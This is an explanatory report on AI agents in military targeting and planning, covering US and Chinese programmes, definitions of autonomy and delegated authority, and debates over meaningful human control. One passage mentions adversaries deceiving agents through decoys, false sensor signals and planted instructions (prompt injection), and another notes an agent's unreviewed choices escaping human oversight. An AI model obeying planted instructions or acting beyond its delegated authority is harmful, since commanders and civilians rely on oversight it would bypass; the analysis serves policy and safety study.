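# Agentic AI in Military Use: Human Control, Accountability and the Case for International Agreement

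## How military AI agents work and what armed forces use them for

A military AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal its users set by planning steps, using tools and acting on the results. It is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent continues until it reaches the goal, hits a limit on what it may do, or needs a person to decide something. Armed forces want agents mainly for work done before anyone fires, such as sifting intelligence, drafting plans and matching weapons to targets, and also for defending computer networks. In June 2026, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) launched a set of agents for targeting work.

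Agents differ from autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Diplomats have been discussing those weapons for more than a decade. Agents are newer and raise a different worry, that a person may still give the order to fire but software will have done most of the work leading up to it. Supporters of adoption expect faster and better-informed decisions. Critics doubt that people can supervise such work or answer for it, and some want governments to agree on limits early.

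### The agent loop

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) describes an agent as a model plus "scaffolding", which is the ordinary software around the model. Nichols runs dozens of agents on home hardware as a hobby and wants the Pentagon to organise agents under commanders as it does troops. A language model only produces text, but that text can include a request, for instance to search a satellite archive for images of a certain area taken since midnight. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input, the model produces another request, and the cycle repeats. The scaffolding also stores notes to feed back to the model, which otherwise keeps nothing from one call to the next. Finally, it holds the agent's permissions, which make up its delegated authority, meaning what it may start or complete without human approval. This can be much less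 than what the agent is able to do.

In a hypothetical example of the loop, a commander types, "Find the mobile missile launcher that left its garrison last night, and keep strike options ready." The staff have allowed the agent to search intelligence databases, redirect three surveillance drones and draft strike options, but not to order a strike.

1. **Read the goal.** The agent takes in the order along with its standing instructions: the boundaries of the area, the rules for strikes, its own permissions. Two parts of the order are vague. "The launcher" has to become a description that a search can use, such as a truck of a certain length and number of axles. "Ready" has to become a condition, perhaps an aircraft within fifteen minutes' reach.
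2. **Plan.** It breaks the job into smaller ones: establish when the launcher left, list the roads that can bear its weight, search them, match weapons to whatever turns up.
3. **Call a tool.** It requests satellite images of the garrison and the roads.
4. **Observe the result.** The images show an empty shelter and thick cloud over the northern road.
5. **Revise.** Since the images are useless there, the agent sends a drone up the northern road and searches intercepted radio traffic while the drone flies.
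6. **Repeat.** The drone's video shows two long trucks under trees, two kilometres apart. After more searches the agent rates the first as the probable launcher and the second as a civilian crane. It pairs the first with an aircraft and with a ground-launched missile, estimates how many people live nearby, and puts two options on the commander's screen.
7. **Remember.** It records that the second truck is a crane. When the launcher moves an hour later, the search resumes from that note, whether or not the note is right.

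Nobody told the agent to send a drone north or to set the second truck aside. It had permission for both.

Older military software could do parts of this, but Davidovic (2026) writes in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that it could not take on a new goal in the middle of an operation. Programmers had to anticipate each condition, such as an object crossing a perimeter, and code it before deployment. Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, imagines a commander who learns that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks an agent in plain words to find the right one. The agent can turn that request into a search across every available sensor. She names four features that make agents attractive for such work: initiative, interpretation, the pursuit of goals through sub-goals, and a memory that changes as the work proceeds.

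### From finding a target to striking it

The kill chain is soldiers' term for the sequence from finding and identifying a target to attacking it and assessing the result. American forces often divide it into six steps. In the launcher example, these are searching the roads (find), pinning down the launcher's position (fix), watching it as it moves (track), choosing a weapon and weighing the effects (target), striking (engage) and examining the wreckage (assess). The agent works on the first four steps and stops before the strike.

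Much of the early part of the chain is data fusion, the combining of reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. This is difficult because sources disagree. In Davidovic's example, a radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles per hour while a camera measures it at 38. A conventional system needs a rule written for that pair of sensors, or it may show two vehicles. An agent could use the context, including the angle of view and the delay on each feed, to infer that there is only one.

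Fusion, intelligence analysis and planning come before the decision to attack. Software that does this work but formally leaves the decision to a person is called a decision-support system. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user picks a target that AI has detected, compares the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the effects on a video feed. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that AI now also supports estimates of collateral damage. An agent can run several of these tasks in a row without a person starting each one.

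International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets three duties that bear on every attack:

- Distinction obliges the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. In the example it turns on whether the first truck really is the launcher and the second really a crane.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. No formula converts one into the other. Someone has to judge how much a single launcher is worth, that day, against the people in the nearest houses.
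- Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, sets out these duties most fully. China is a party to it and the United States is not, though the United States recognises all three duties in its military manual on the law of war.

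### Why armed forces want agents

The most basic reason for using AI agents is that armies now collect far more data than they can read. A single F-35 fighter produces terabytes of data during and after a flight, and analysts often lack the time to turn the data they have into anything a commander can use (Rickli and Knappe, 2026). *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, the source of these points, was written for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation with Swiss government support. Drones and satellites add more data every month. An image that shows a launcher is useless if nobody examines it in time.

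Armed forces also want agents to speed up decisions. Rickli and Knappe put traditional military planning cycles at 24 to 72 hours, and a mobile launcher can hide, fire and move in a fraction of that time. A force that decides faster can act before its opponent has finished reacting to the last move. Agents could also reduce the number of people needed for some work. They could take over routine tasks such as tracking spare parts, which would free staff for harder work, and help a few operators direct large drone fleets.

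Another use for agents is defence. A cyberattack can be over before a human defender has read the first alert, so a military that keeps a person at each step of its response may lose. Rickli and Knappe note that interceptor drones on US bases already react much faster than manually controlled systems. Agents could also keep working when jamming cuts a unit off from its headquarters, which is a large part of Nichols's argument for training them to act on a commander's intent.

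Advocates add that an army cannot opt out alone. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, quotes the Pentagon's top AI officer calling "unilateral disarmament" the wrong answer to calls for a slowdown. There is also a humanitarian argument that better awareness of a battlefield could help protect the civilians on it, for example through early warning or ceasefire monitoring. Rickli and Knappe take this argument seriously but note that people also promised earlier technologies would lift the fog of war, and that many of those promises failed because the technologies brought complications of their own.

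### What the United States uses, tests and plans

American policy rests on a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which commits the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). The memo orders seven "pace-setting projects", two of them explicitly about agents. Agent Network covers battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Enterprise Agents covers office work. The department is to give troops new commercial models within 30 days of public release. Its contracts for AI services are to allow "any lawful use", the kind of term at issue in its later dispute with Anthropic, which makes Claude. The department declares that "Speed wins" and tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between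 what a system does and what its users intend.

Agent Network followed in June. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners, and the technology builds on work by Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The department stated that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It therefore closely resembles the launcher example, in which the software prepares the options and a person chooses. The department promised rigorous testing throughout development and fielding but gave no error rates, so the announcement is evidence that the tool exists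 and of what the department wants from it, but not of how well it works.

Combat use is better documented for AI in general than for agents. US Central Command said its forces were using a range of AI tools to manage data in the campaign against Iran, where they hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Bloomberg Government, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, March 2026). Rickli and Knappe cite reports that Maven, with Claude built in, proposed hundreds of targets there and ranked them by importance. Neither account shows a system planning and carrying out its own sequence of steps, as an agent would. Lattice, a battle-management platform from the company Anduril, combines data from thousands of sensors, but Davidovic finds no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it.

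The most widespread use is more ordinary. GenAI.mil gives the department's staff access to commercial models, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office. Graham's figure of more than 2 million users in one week in September 2026 is about two thirds of the January memo's goal of reaching three million people. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, reported a smaller group of heavy users. These figures count users of the platform, most of whom may never have run an agent.

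Several projects are still being tested or planned. U.S. Army researchers are testing a planning system, COA-GPT, with soldiers who direct agents by drawing on a shared map. The Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes communicating a commander's intent clearly to machines as the "major scientific hurdle". In network defence, a task force under Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team of agents, with roles such as network analyst, according to the news report *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

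Work to link agents with drones is also under way. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, opened a prize contest worth up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles. According to DIU (2026), the general in charge of the partner drone group wanted people to command the machines in plain language, as they already command troops, rather than by clicking through menus. He also wanted the human always to understand what the system was doing and why. Davidovic thinks language-model agents are the obvious way to meet these requirements and may be the only way.

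A planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. A new command of this rank needs authorisation from Congress, but officials wrote in the memo that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no law. Vincent's article covers drones and other unmanned systems and does not mention software agents. The command would use such agents if an orchestrator of the kind DIU wants ended up directing its fleets.

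Vendors are more confident. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises a 36% cut in planning time from Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses agents to draft and wargame plans at the Pacific and European commands. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, which Google sponsored, reports that defence personnel have deployed more than half a million custom agents since Google's agent-building tool reached GenAI.mil. Both companies sell the products in question. The 36% figure may be accurate, but it measures planning speed, not the quality of the plans. The deployment figure doesn't show how many of the agents do more than summarise a document.

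### What China is doing

Rickli and Knappe are less specific about China. They write that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is exploring collaboration among multiple agents as part of "intelligentized warfare", the PLA's term for war in which AI plays a central role. A Chinese university team reportedly used a DeepSeek model to generate 10,000 military simulation scenarios in 48 seconds, though the scenarios may not be useful to planners. In January 2026 the PLA confirmed tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones. Rickli and Knappe classify this as human coordination of many simple machines or flight along scripted routes, rather than a swarm of agents making its own tactical choices.

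The strongest evidence that agents are in use comes from espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese actors had used agents to an unprecedented degree in a campaign against 30 organisations worldwide, including government agencies. This shows that capable operators in China have used agents against real targets, but not that the PLA has fielded them. Rickli and Knappe describe nothing in China comparable to Agent Network, and they found it unclear how far Russia, Ukraine and Israel had gone.

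### How mature the technology is

Rickli and Knappe sort possible military uses by how close they are to working and by what they would do for an armed force. "Analytical enablers" help people understand and plan, "force multipliers" let the same force do more, and "disruptors" could change the terms of conflict altogether.

| Maturity, as of April 2026 | Analytical enabler | Force multiplier | Disruptor |
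|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated since 2024 | Some agent capabilities in controlled and experimental settings | Partly autonomous cyber attacks | Proof-of-concept malware that adapts its tactics to a limited degree |
| Plausible in one to three years | Better situational awareness; decision support and automated planning; wargaming; courses of action that update with events | Autonomous writing of military code; fully autonomous cyber attacks from start to finish | Autonomous influence operations |
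| Speculative, beyond three years | None listed | Agent-run autonomous weapons; defensive agents for physical deterrence; closer human–machine teams in combat | Fully adaptive malware; decentralised swarms; agent-enabled biological risks |

Every entry in the first column is in the top two rows. This suggests that upstream uses are the closest to being fielded, while agents that operate weapons on their own are still years away.

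The paper is generally cautious about agents. It cites an experiment with a company staffed entirely by agents, in which even the best performers completed only a quarter of their tasks, and it describes the improvement in reliability over two years as modest. Part of this assessment is already out of date. The paper expected decision support to be one to three years away, but the Pentagon launched a product for it within about two months, whatever its quality. Agents can also handle longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. That length was four minutes in 2023. By August 2026, Nichols reports, it had passed 16 hours, the most that METR can reliably measure. This is a 240-fold rise, or nearly eight doublings in at most about three and a half years, roughly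 one every five months. Rickli and Knappe had cited a doubling time of seven months.

Their point about reliability holds up better. A model that succeeds only half the time is unreliable, and its failures can be surprising. Nichols notes that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six tries but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had managed. Small error rates also compound over long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never catches its own mistakes, will finish a 70-step job without error only about half the time. Agents do catch some of their mistakes, so the real figure should be higher, but how much higher will vary with the job.

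Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites a broader doubt from Vishal Sikka, a former senior executive at the software company SAP. Sikka argues that language models can perform only so many operations for each word-like unit they process, so even a good model will make errors on a task that needs more computation than that. The argument applies most strongly to a model working alone. An agent can hand the heavy computation to a tool, as the launcher agent would leave the tracking of a vehicle to a tracking program, but it still has to decide which tool's answer to use.

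METR's tasks also don't include an enemy trying to deceive the agent. An enemy who knows that an agent is searching the northern road can park a decoy there, feed false signals to the sensors, or plant text in a document that the agent will read as an instruction (prompt injection). Rickli and Knappe list vulnerability to all three among the weaknesses of military agents, and a rising score on software tasks is little evidence of how well an agent would cope with them.

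## What autonomy means for a military agent

The harm a decoy can do depends on what the deceived agent may do next. If the launcher agent may only draft strike options, an officer still has a chance to notice that the "launcher" is made of plywood. If the agent may also fire, that chance is gone. The software could be the same in both cases, and equally good at its job. People often use "autonomy" for the skill and for the permission alike, so it helps to have three terms:

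- Autonomy is the capacity of a system to act without a human choosing each action.
- Agency is the degree to which a system can adaptably pursue complex goals in complex settings with little direct supervision.
- Delegated authority, as before, is what a system may start or complete without human approval.

Authority is the easiest to change. If the staff withdraw the launcher agent's permission to redirect drones, its authority shrinks at once without any change to the software. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, compares this to an employee who can do a job well but still needs a signature. It rates capability and permission on separate five-step scales, and capability only limits how high permission can go. Some weapons already work this way. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions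 Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack.

An agent's autonomy can change while its authority stays the same. Suppose staff allow the agent to search the satellite archive alone, but the archive has no connection for outside software, so an analyst has to type in each search. Once engineers connect the two, the agent can search without the analyst, under the same permission. Agency can also change by itself. A better language model might help the agent cope when the launcher unexpectedly boards a ferry, with the same permissions and supervision as before.

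The difference between agency and autonomy is easier to see outside the military. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, consider them to have no agency because they act only within the factory and affect only the product. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe the opposite case, an agent with many tools that repeatedly stops to ask its user for feedback. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without its user, so requiring approval lowers its autonomy. That definition works for a software company, which both builds the agent and sets its permissions. In an army, engineers build the agent and a commander sets its permissions, which is a good reason to keep agency and autonomy as separate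 terms.

### The four components of agency

The definition of agency above comes from an OpenAI white paper. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, break it into four components:

- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can handle. Finding a hidden launcher is harder than checking whether a photograph contains a truck.
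- Environmental complexity is how complicated the settings are in which the system can succeed. A setting is more complex if it spans several fields, involves many parties, lasts a long time or calls for several tools.
- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected, such as cloud over the northern road.
- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably reach its goal with little human intervention or supervision.

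All four components are matters of degree, and Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between an "agent" and a model like GPT-4. The last component is nearly the same as autonomy, so a large change in autonomy also changes agency slightly. Rickli and Knappe conclude that a system can be autonomous without being agentic, but not agentic without some autonomy.

OpenAI credits its four components to Chan and colleagues, whose own list is different: underspecification (the system gets a goal without instructions for reaching it), directness of impact (its actions affect the world without a human in between), goal-directedness and long-term planning. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed systems, uses this second list. The two lists give the same result for most systems but can differ for an agent that drafts strike options for a commander. Such an agent can score highly on all four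 of OpenAI's components, since its goal is to produce options and it does so by itself, but it scores low on directness of impact because a person stands between the options and the strike. Whether it counts as highly agentic therefore depends partly on how much protection one thinks that person provides.

### In, on and out of the loop

The most common terms for human control describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until someone approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless someone watching stops it. With the human out of the loop, it attacks without anyone able to approve or stop it.

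Just Security roughly matches the first two labels to Pentagon categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but an operator can step in. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the Pentagon revised its policy in 2023, pointed out that the policy never used the phrase "human in the loop".

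These labels suit a missile fairly well, since the decision that matters most is whether to attack a particular target. An agent makes many smaller choices first, and all three labels can apply to the same system on the same night. In the launcher example, the commander is in the loop for the strike, and an officer who can see the drones on a map and call them back is on the loop for their movements. Everyone is out of the loop when the agent sets the second truck aside as a crane, because nobody knows that there was a choice to make. Anyone forced to pick one label will probably pick "in the loop", because people worry about the strike. But if the "crane" was the launcher, the mistake happened when the agent classified the truck, which no human was overseeing.

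Davidovic describes this as a relocation of initiative and interpretation from people to software. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about search. An agent that chooses which sources to query in effect has a right to decide, because its choice determines what information is available to the commander. An organisation that lets an agent choose its sources can hand over that right without deciding to do so.

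The labels also leave out who decides when a person gets involved. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish a checkpoint, where the agent stops at a fixed step every time, from an escalation, where it stops because it judges that it needs help. Either could be described as having a human in the loop. But an agent that is confidently wrong won't escalate, so escalation gives little protection against the errors that most need checking.

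Feng and colleagues offer a finer scale based on the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads, an approver hears from the agent only about obstacles or consequential actions, and an observer watches and can shut it down. This is an improvement, but giving each agent a single role would bring back the same problem, so it seems better to assign a role to each kind of action. The commander could then be an approver for strikes and an observer for drone movements. Someone would also have to write down who, if anyone, reviews the trucks that the agent rules out.

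### The CSIS taxonomy

Companies have not settled what an agent is either. *Lost in Definition*, a January 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared leading firms' definitions on seven features: autonomy, use of a language model, learning, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. Autonomy was the only feature that all the firms required, but they disagreed on what it meant. Amazon's cloud business and IBM describe a range that starts with simple systems following strict rules. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey suggests that a model that writes a sonnet on request is already a rudimentary agent.

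CSIS traces some of the confusion to three philosophical views of where agency is:

- On the internalist view, agency belongs to the technical system itself, in how it represents the world and turns inputs into actions. Evaluators who hold this view test the model. They would check whether the launcher agent can tell a launcher from a crane.
- The embodied view places agency in the interaction between a system and its surroundings. It leads to field trials, with real cloud and real decoys, and to limits on where the system may operate.
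- On the relational view, agency arises from the arrangement of technology, people and institutions. An evaluator would ask who used to check the second truck, and whether a junior officer would feel able to question the agent's answer.

CSIS thinks the relational view suits defence best, since agents will work inside staffs and chains of command, and keeps the other two for narrower jobs such as certifying a vehicle. It turns the view into six questions for classifying any system, which the launcher agent can illustrate:

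1. Where does it sit in the workflow? It gathers information and generates options, and it also moves drones.
2. What may it start by itself, and what needs approval? It may search and redirect drones, but a strike needs the commander.
3. Does it work with people, with other agents or with both? It works with a commander and staff.
4. Who is responsible when it acts: developers, operators, commanders or institutions? The order in the example doesn't settle this.
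5. How do earlier design and workflow choices shape its output? Engineers chose its databases long before that night, and its own note about the crane steers every later search.
6. Which human routines does it disrupt, and how? Analysts who once looked at every truck may now see only the probable launcher.

CSIS calls this a capability-based taxonomy, which is an odd name because none of the questions is about how capable the system is. They are mostly about the system's authority and surroundings, which makes them useful because a product description leaves those out. But the answers describe a deployment rather than a product, so a military would have to work through the questions again for each headquarters that installs the same software.

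### Five hard cases

Applying the three definitions to real and planned systems gives the following results.

| Case | Autonomous? | Agentic? | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ship-defence gun | Yes | Barely | Fire at incoming objects that meet preset criteria, while the crew leave it in automatic mode |
| Loitering munition | Depends on the model and its settings | Slightly | Ranges from completing an attack on a target a person chose to choosing the target |
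| Planning agent whose options a human approves | Yes, in planning | Yes | Choose sources, rank options and discard them, but not strike |
| Agent directing a drone swarm from spoken orders | Yes | Yes | Whatever the order grants, which may be unclear |
| Cyber agent with no physical weapon | Yes | Yes | Whatever its orders and access rights allow, possibly including disabling systems |

A ship-defence gun such as the US Navy's Phalanx can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile faster than a sailor could react. It is an autonomous weapon system by the usual definition, with authority to use lethal force, but it has one goal and almost no ability to adapt. This narrow task makes its wide authority easier to accept. Systems that defend crewed platforms, as this gun does, are among those the Pentagon exempts from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, according to DefenseScoop's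 *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

Loitering munitions, drones that circle an area and then dive into a target, vary in how autonomous they are, as examples from Just Security show. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, could find and destroy enemy radars without help and was arguably autonomous. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target after losing their data link, but only one that a person had already picked. The Turkish Kargu-2 is the hardest to classify. Some analysts concluded from a United Nations report on Libya that it had attacked there autonomously, but its maker disputes this and says that a human operator performs its strikes. An observer who sees only the drone and the wreckage may be unable to tell which account is right.

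Older definitions handle the planning agent worst. Richard and colleagues imagine one that receives a campaign objective, remembers earlier sessions and passes parts of the job to other agents, which model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. When the enemy moves, it changes its priorities without being asked. It has a good deal of autonomy and agency, but it is not an autonomous weapon system, because a human approves the options. The Department of War's assurance that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously can therefore be accurate and still leave open how much authority the agents have over which options the commander sees. Safin and Balta regard an agent that can only read and report as relatively safe even at high autonomy, because it can't alter any official record. But their examples come from public administration, and a wrong briefing about a new law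 is easier to correct than a wrong military briefing about a truck if someone acts on it within minutes.

It can be unclear what an order allows a swarm agent to do. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows for a "specific target group", but it is unclear whether the scattered tanks still are one. An agent of the kind DIU wants would sit between the commander's spoken order and the drones. If it interpreted "those tanks" to include a tank hidden in a village five kilometres away, it would arguably have selected a target, and a system that the commander thought was semi-autonomous would have become autonomous. Richard and colleagues note that the limits of an agent's authority often stay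 ambiguous when people delegate high-level goals.

The cyber agent may be the most agentic of the five. Shavit and colleagues stress that agency does not depend on having a body, and that many digital systems have more of it than most robots do. An agent defending a network might notice an intrusion, trace it, write new code and shut down a server while its operators are asleep. Its authority should depend partly on which of those actions someone can reverse. Safin and Balta argue that reversibility is a property of the action, whoever approves it. Blocking a connection is easy to undo, but wiping a disk may not be. Yet the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy in weapons, excludes both autonomous cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms.

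### What a loose definition costs

In procurement, the immediate risk is buying the wrong product. CSIS warns that if a contract asks for "agentic capabilities" without saying what the system must do, very different products will satisfy it. The buyer may get a renamed chatbot. Rickli and Knappe call this "agent washing" and cite a 2025 estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of self-described agent vendors sold truly agentic products. Understating a system's autonomy is more dangerous. A vendor can market a powerful system as a simple assistant to avoid scrutiny, and a headquarters may then discover that the system has more autonomy than anyone intended. Asking vendors to list which actions a product can start without approval would help with both problems, and CSIS proposes similar "capability sheets".

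Testers need to know what kind of system they have, because the usual methods assume that it will stay the same and behave within known bounds. Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices, mainly from American, British and NATO documents, and identified eight such assumptions, all of which they argue agents weaken. An agent with memory will have changed a month after its test, and it may have gained tools that the testers never saw. They infer this from how agents and tests work rather than from experiments on fielded agents, but it is hard to see how a one-off test could account for later changes in an agent's memory. Most evaluations of autonomy also rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), although measuring an agent's skill doesn't measure its autonomy. Feng and colleagues recommend measuring how much involvement an agent asks of its user.

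CSIS proposes rigorous trials for "high-autonomy, tool-using agents" and would allow lighter ones for "low-autonomy advisory tools". This leaves a gap for planning agents, which are both highly autonomous and advisory. If officials classify one as advisory, it gets the lighter trials.

A treaty's definition can be too narrow or too broad. Rules limited to weapons that select and attack targets would cover the ship gun and some loitering munitions but miss the planning agent, and probably the cyber agent too. Rules for "AI agents" in McKinsey's sense would also cover a program that writes sonnets. Just Security adds that governments that mean different things by the same words will struggle even to agree on what is happening, and attributes much of the slow progress on autonomous weapons to disputes over definitions. A requirement to keep a human in the loop would be easy to sign and satisfy,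 since the launcher agent already meets it.

Drafters could instead write rules about authority, naming the actions that a person must approve regardless of what software prepares them. Such rules would still apply as the technology changes and would not depend on a definition of an agent. But authority often depends on settings and orders, which a commander can change overnight, and another government would have trouble detecting the change.

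## Whether human judgment survives when agents prepare the decision

Official texts on autonomous weapons mostly call for human judgment, human control or both, rather than a human in the loop. Those terms seem to require more than someone to press a button. How much more depends on the wording and on what the person is meant to contribute.

### Three wordings of the requirement

Campaigners generally ask for "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, told diplomats in March that meaningful responsibility is impossible without it. The word "meaningful" rules out a person who presses a button with no idea of what will follow, but it leaves open how much the person in control has to understand. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, a 2025 essay from the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, raises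 the case of an operator who approves a neural network's decision without being able to grasp its reasoning. People who agree on the phrase could easily disagree on whether that operator has meaningful control.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the American standard: designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. The primer quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Just Security notes that in 2016 American diplomats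 had already defended the vagueness as deliberate.

A commander can therefore meet this standard by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. Yet Pentagon officials and world leaders often say the directive requires a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The directive contains duties that would help the commander in the launcher example. A weapon's data sources must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. Under such a rule, the staff should be able to find out why the second truck disappeared from the list of suspects. But the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which probably includes an agent that sifts data and drafts options. The American standard of human judgment would then apply to the missile but not to the software that proposed its target.

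This could change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. No new version was public by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the latest one available. In June, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* urged the Pentagon to use the update to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon system to include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent sits in a munition or in the software commanding it. That would cover an agent that directs a drone swarm, but not the launcher agent, which cannot fire. CSIS also writes that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would come under the directive, and this broader wording would include the launcher agent.

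Congress may also write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would give the phrase legal force without making it more precise.

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains that the chair had moved this phrase from the section on existing law to the section on duties specific to autonomous weapons. That makes it harder to apply the phrase to an agent that only prepares decisions.

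The draft is more concrete than the American directive about what a person must be able to do. A July 2026 version pairs the requirement with specific measures. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urges states to keep that detail. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants to keep, among other points, the ability to deactivate a weapon and an assurance that only a human can change its target and mission parameters. The second would be awkward to apply to agents, because the launcher agent arguably set a target parameter when it interpreted "the launcher" as a truck of a certain length and number of axles.

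Rivals use different terms for human control, and so do allies. Jeong and Yeo, in *Preventing Blind Trust*, report that Chinese participants in unofficial talks with Americans have begun to spell out what they mean by meaningful human control, a term their American counterparts don't use. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners alone. Human Rights Watch argued in its January 2026 *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that how control is characterised matters more than which term is used. This seems right for agents, because none of the three wordings settles whether a commander who approves an agent's option has exercised enough judgment. To answer that, one has to ask what the judgment is for.

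### Four purposes

Davidovic finds four purposes behind the calls for human judgment:

- **Safety.** A person may notice that a target is wrong before anyone dies.
- **Attribution of responsibility.** If a person made the decision, others can trace a bad outcome back to that person.
- **Dignity.** On this view, killing someone without any human being having considered whether to do it wrongs the victim, even if the strike is accurate.
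- **Institutional stability.** Armies, courts and the law of war assume human decision-makers. Some scholars think only humans can really apply the rules of international humanitarian law, because the authors of those rules had people in mind.

These purposes can conflict. Another American paper from 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argues that automatically identifying and selecting targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. If so, removing people from some steps might improve safety. A commander could still accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon did. But that would do little for dignity, since nobody would have thought about the particular people it killed.

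### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic argued in April 2026 that agents can make human judgment ineffectual even when a human takes the last decision. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents used for data fusion and battle management take over initiative, interpretation, the setting of sub-goals and memory.
2. Those functions largely determine which evidence reaches the human, and so which target gets hit.
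3. Human judgment serves the purposes of the requirement only if it helps explain the outcome.
4. Agents in these roles therefore cannot meet the requirement in lethal settings.

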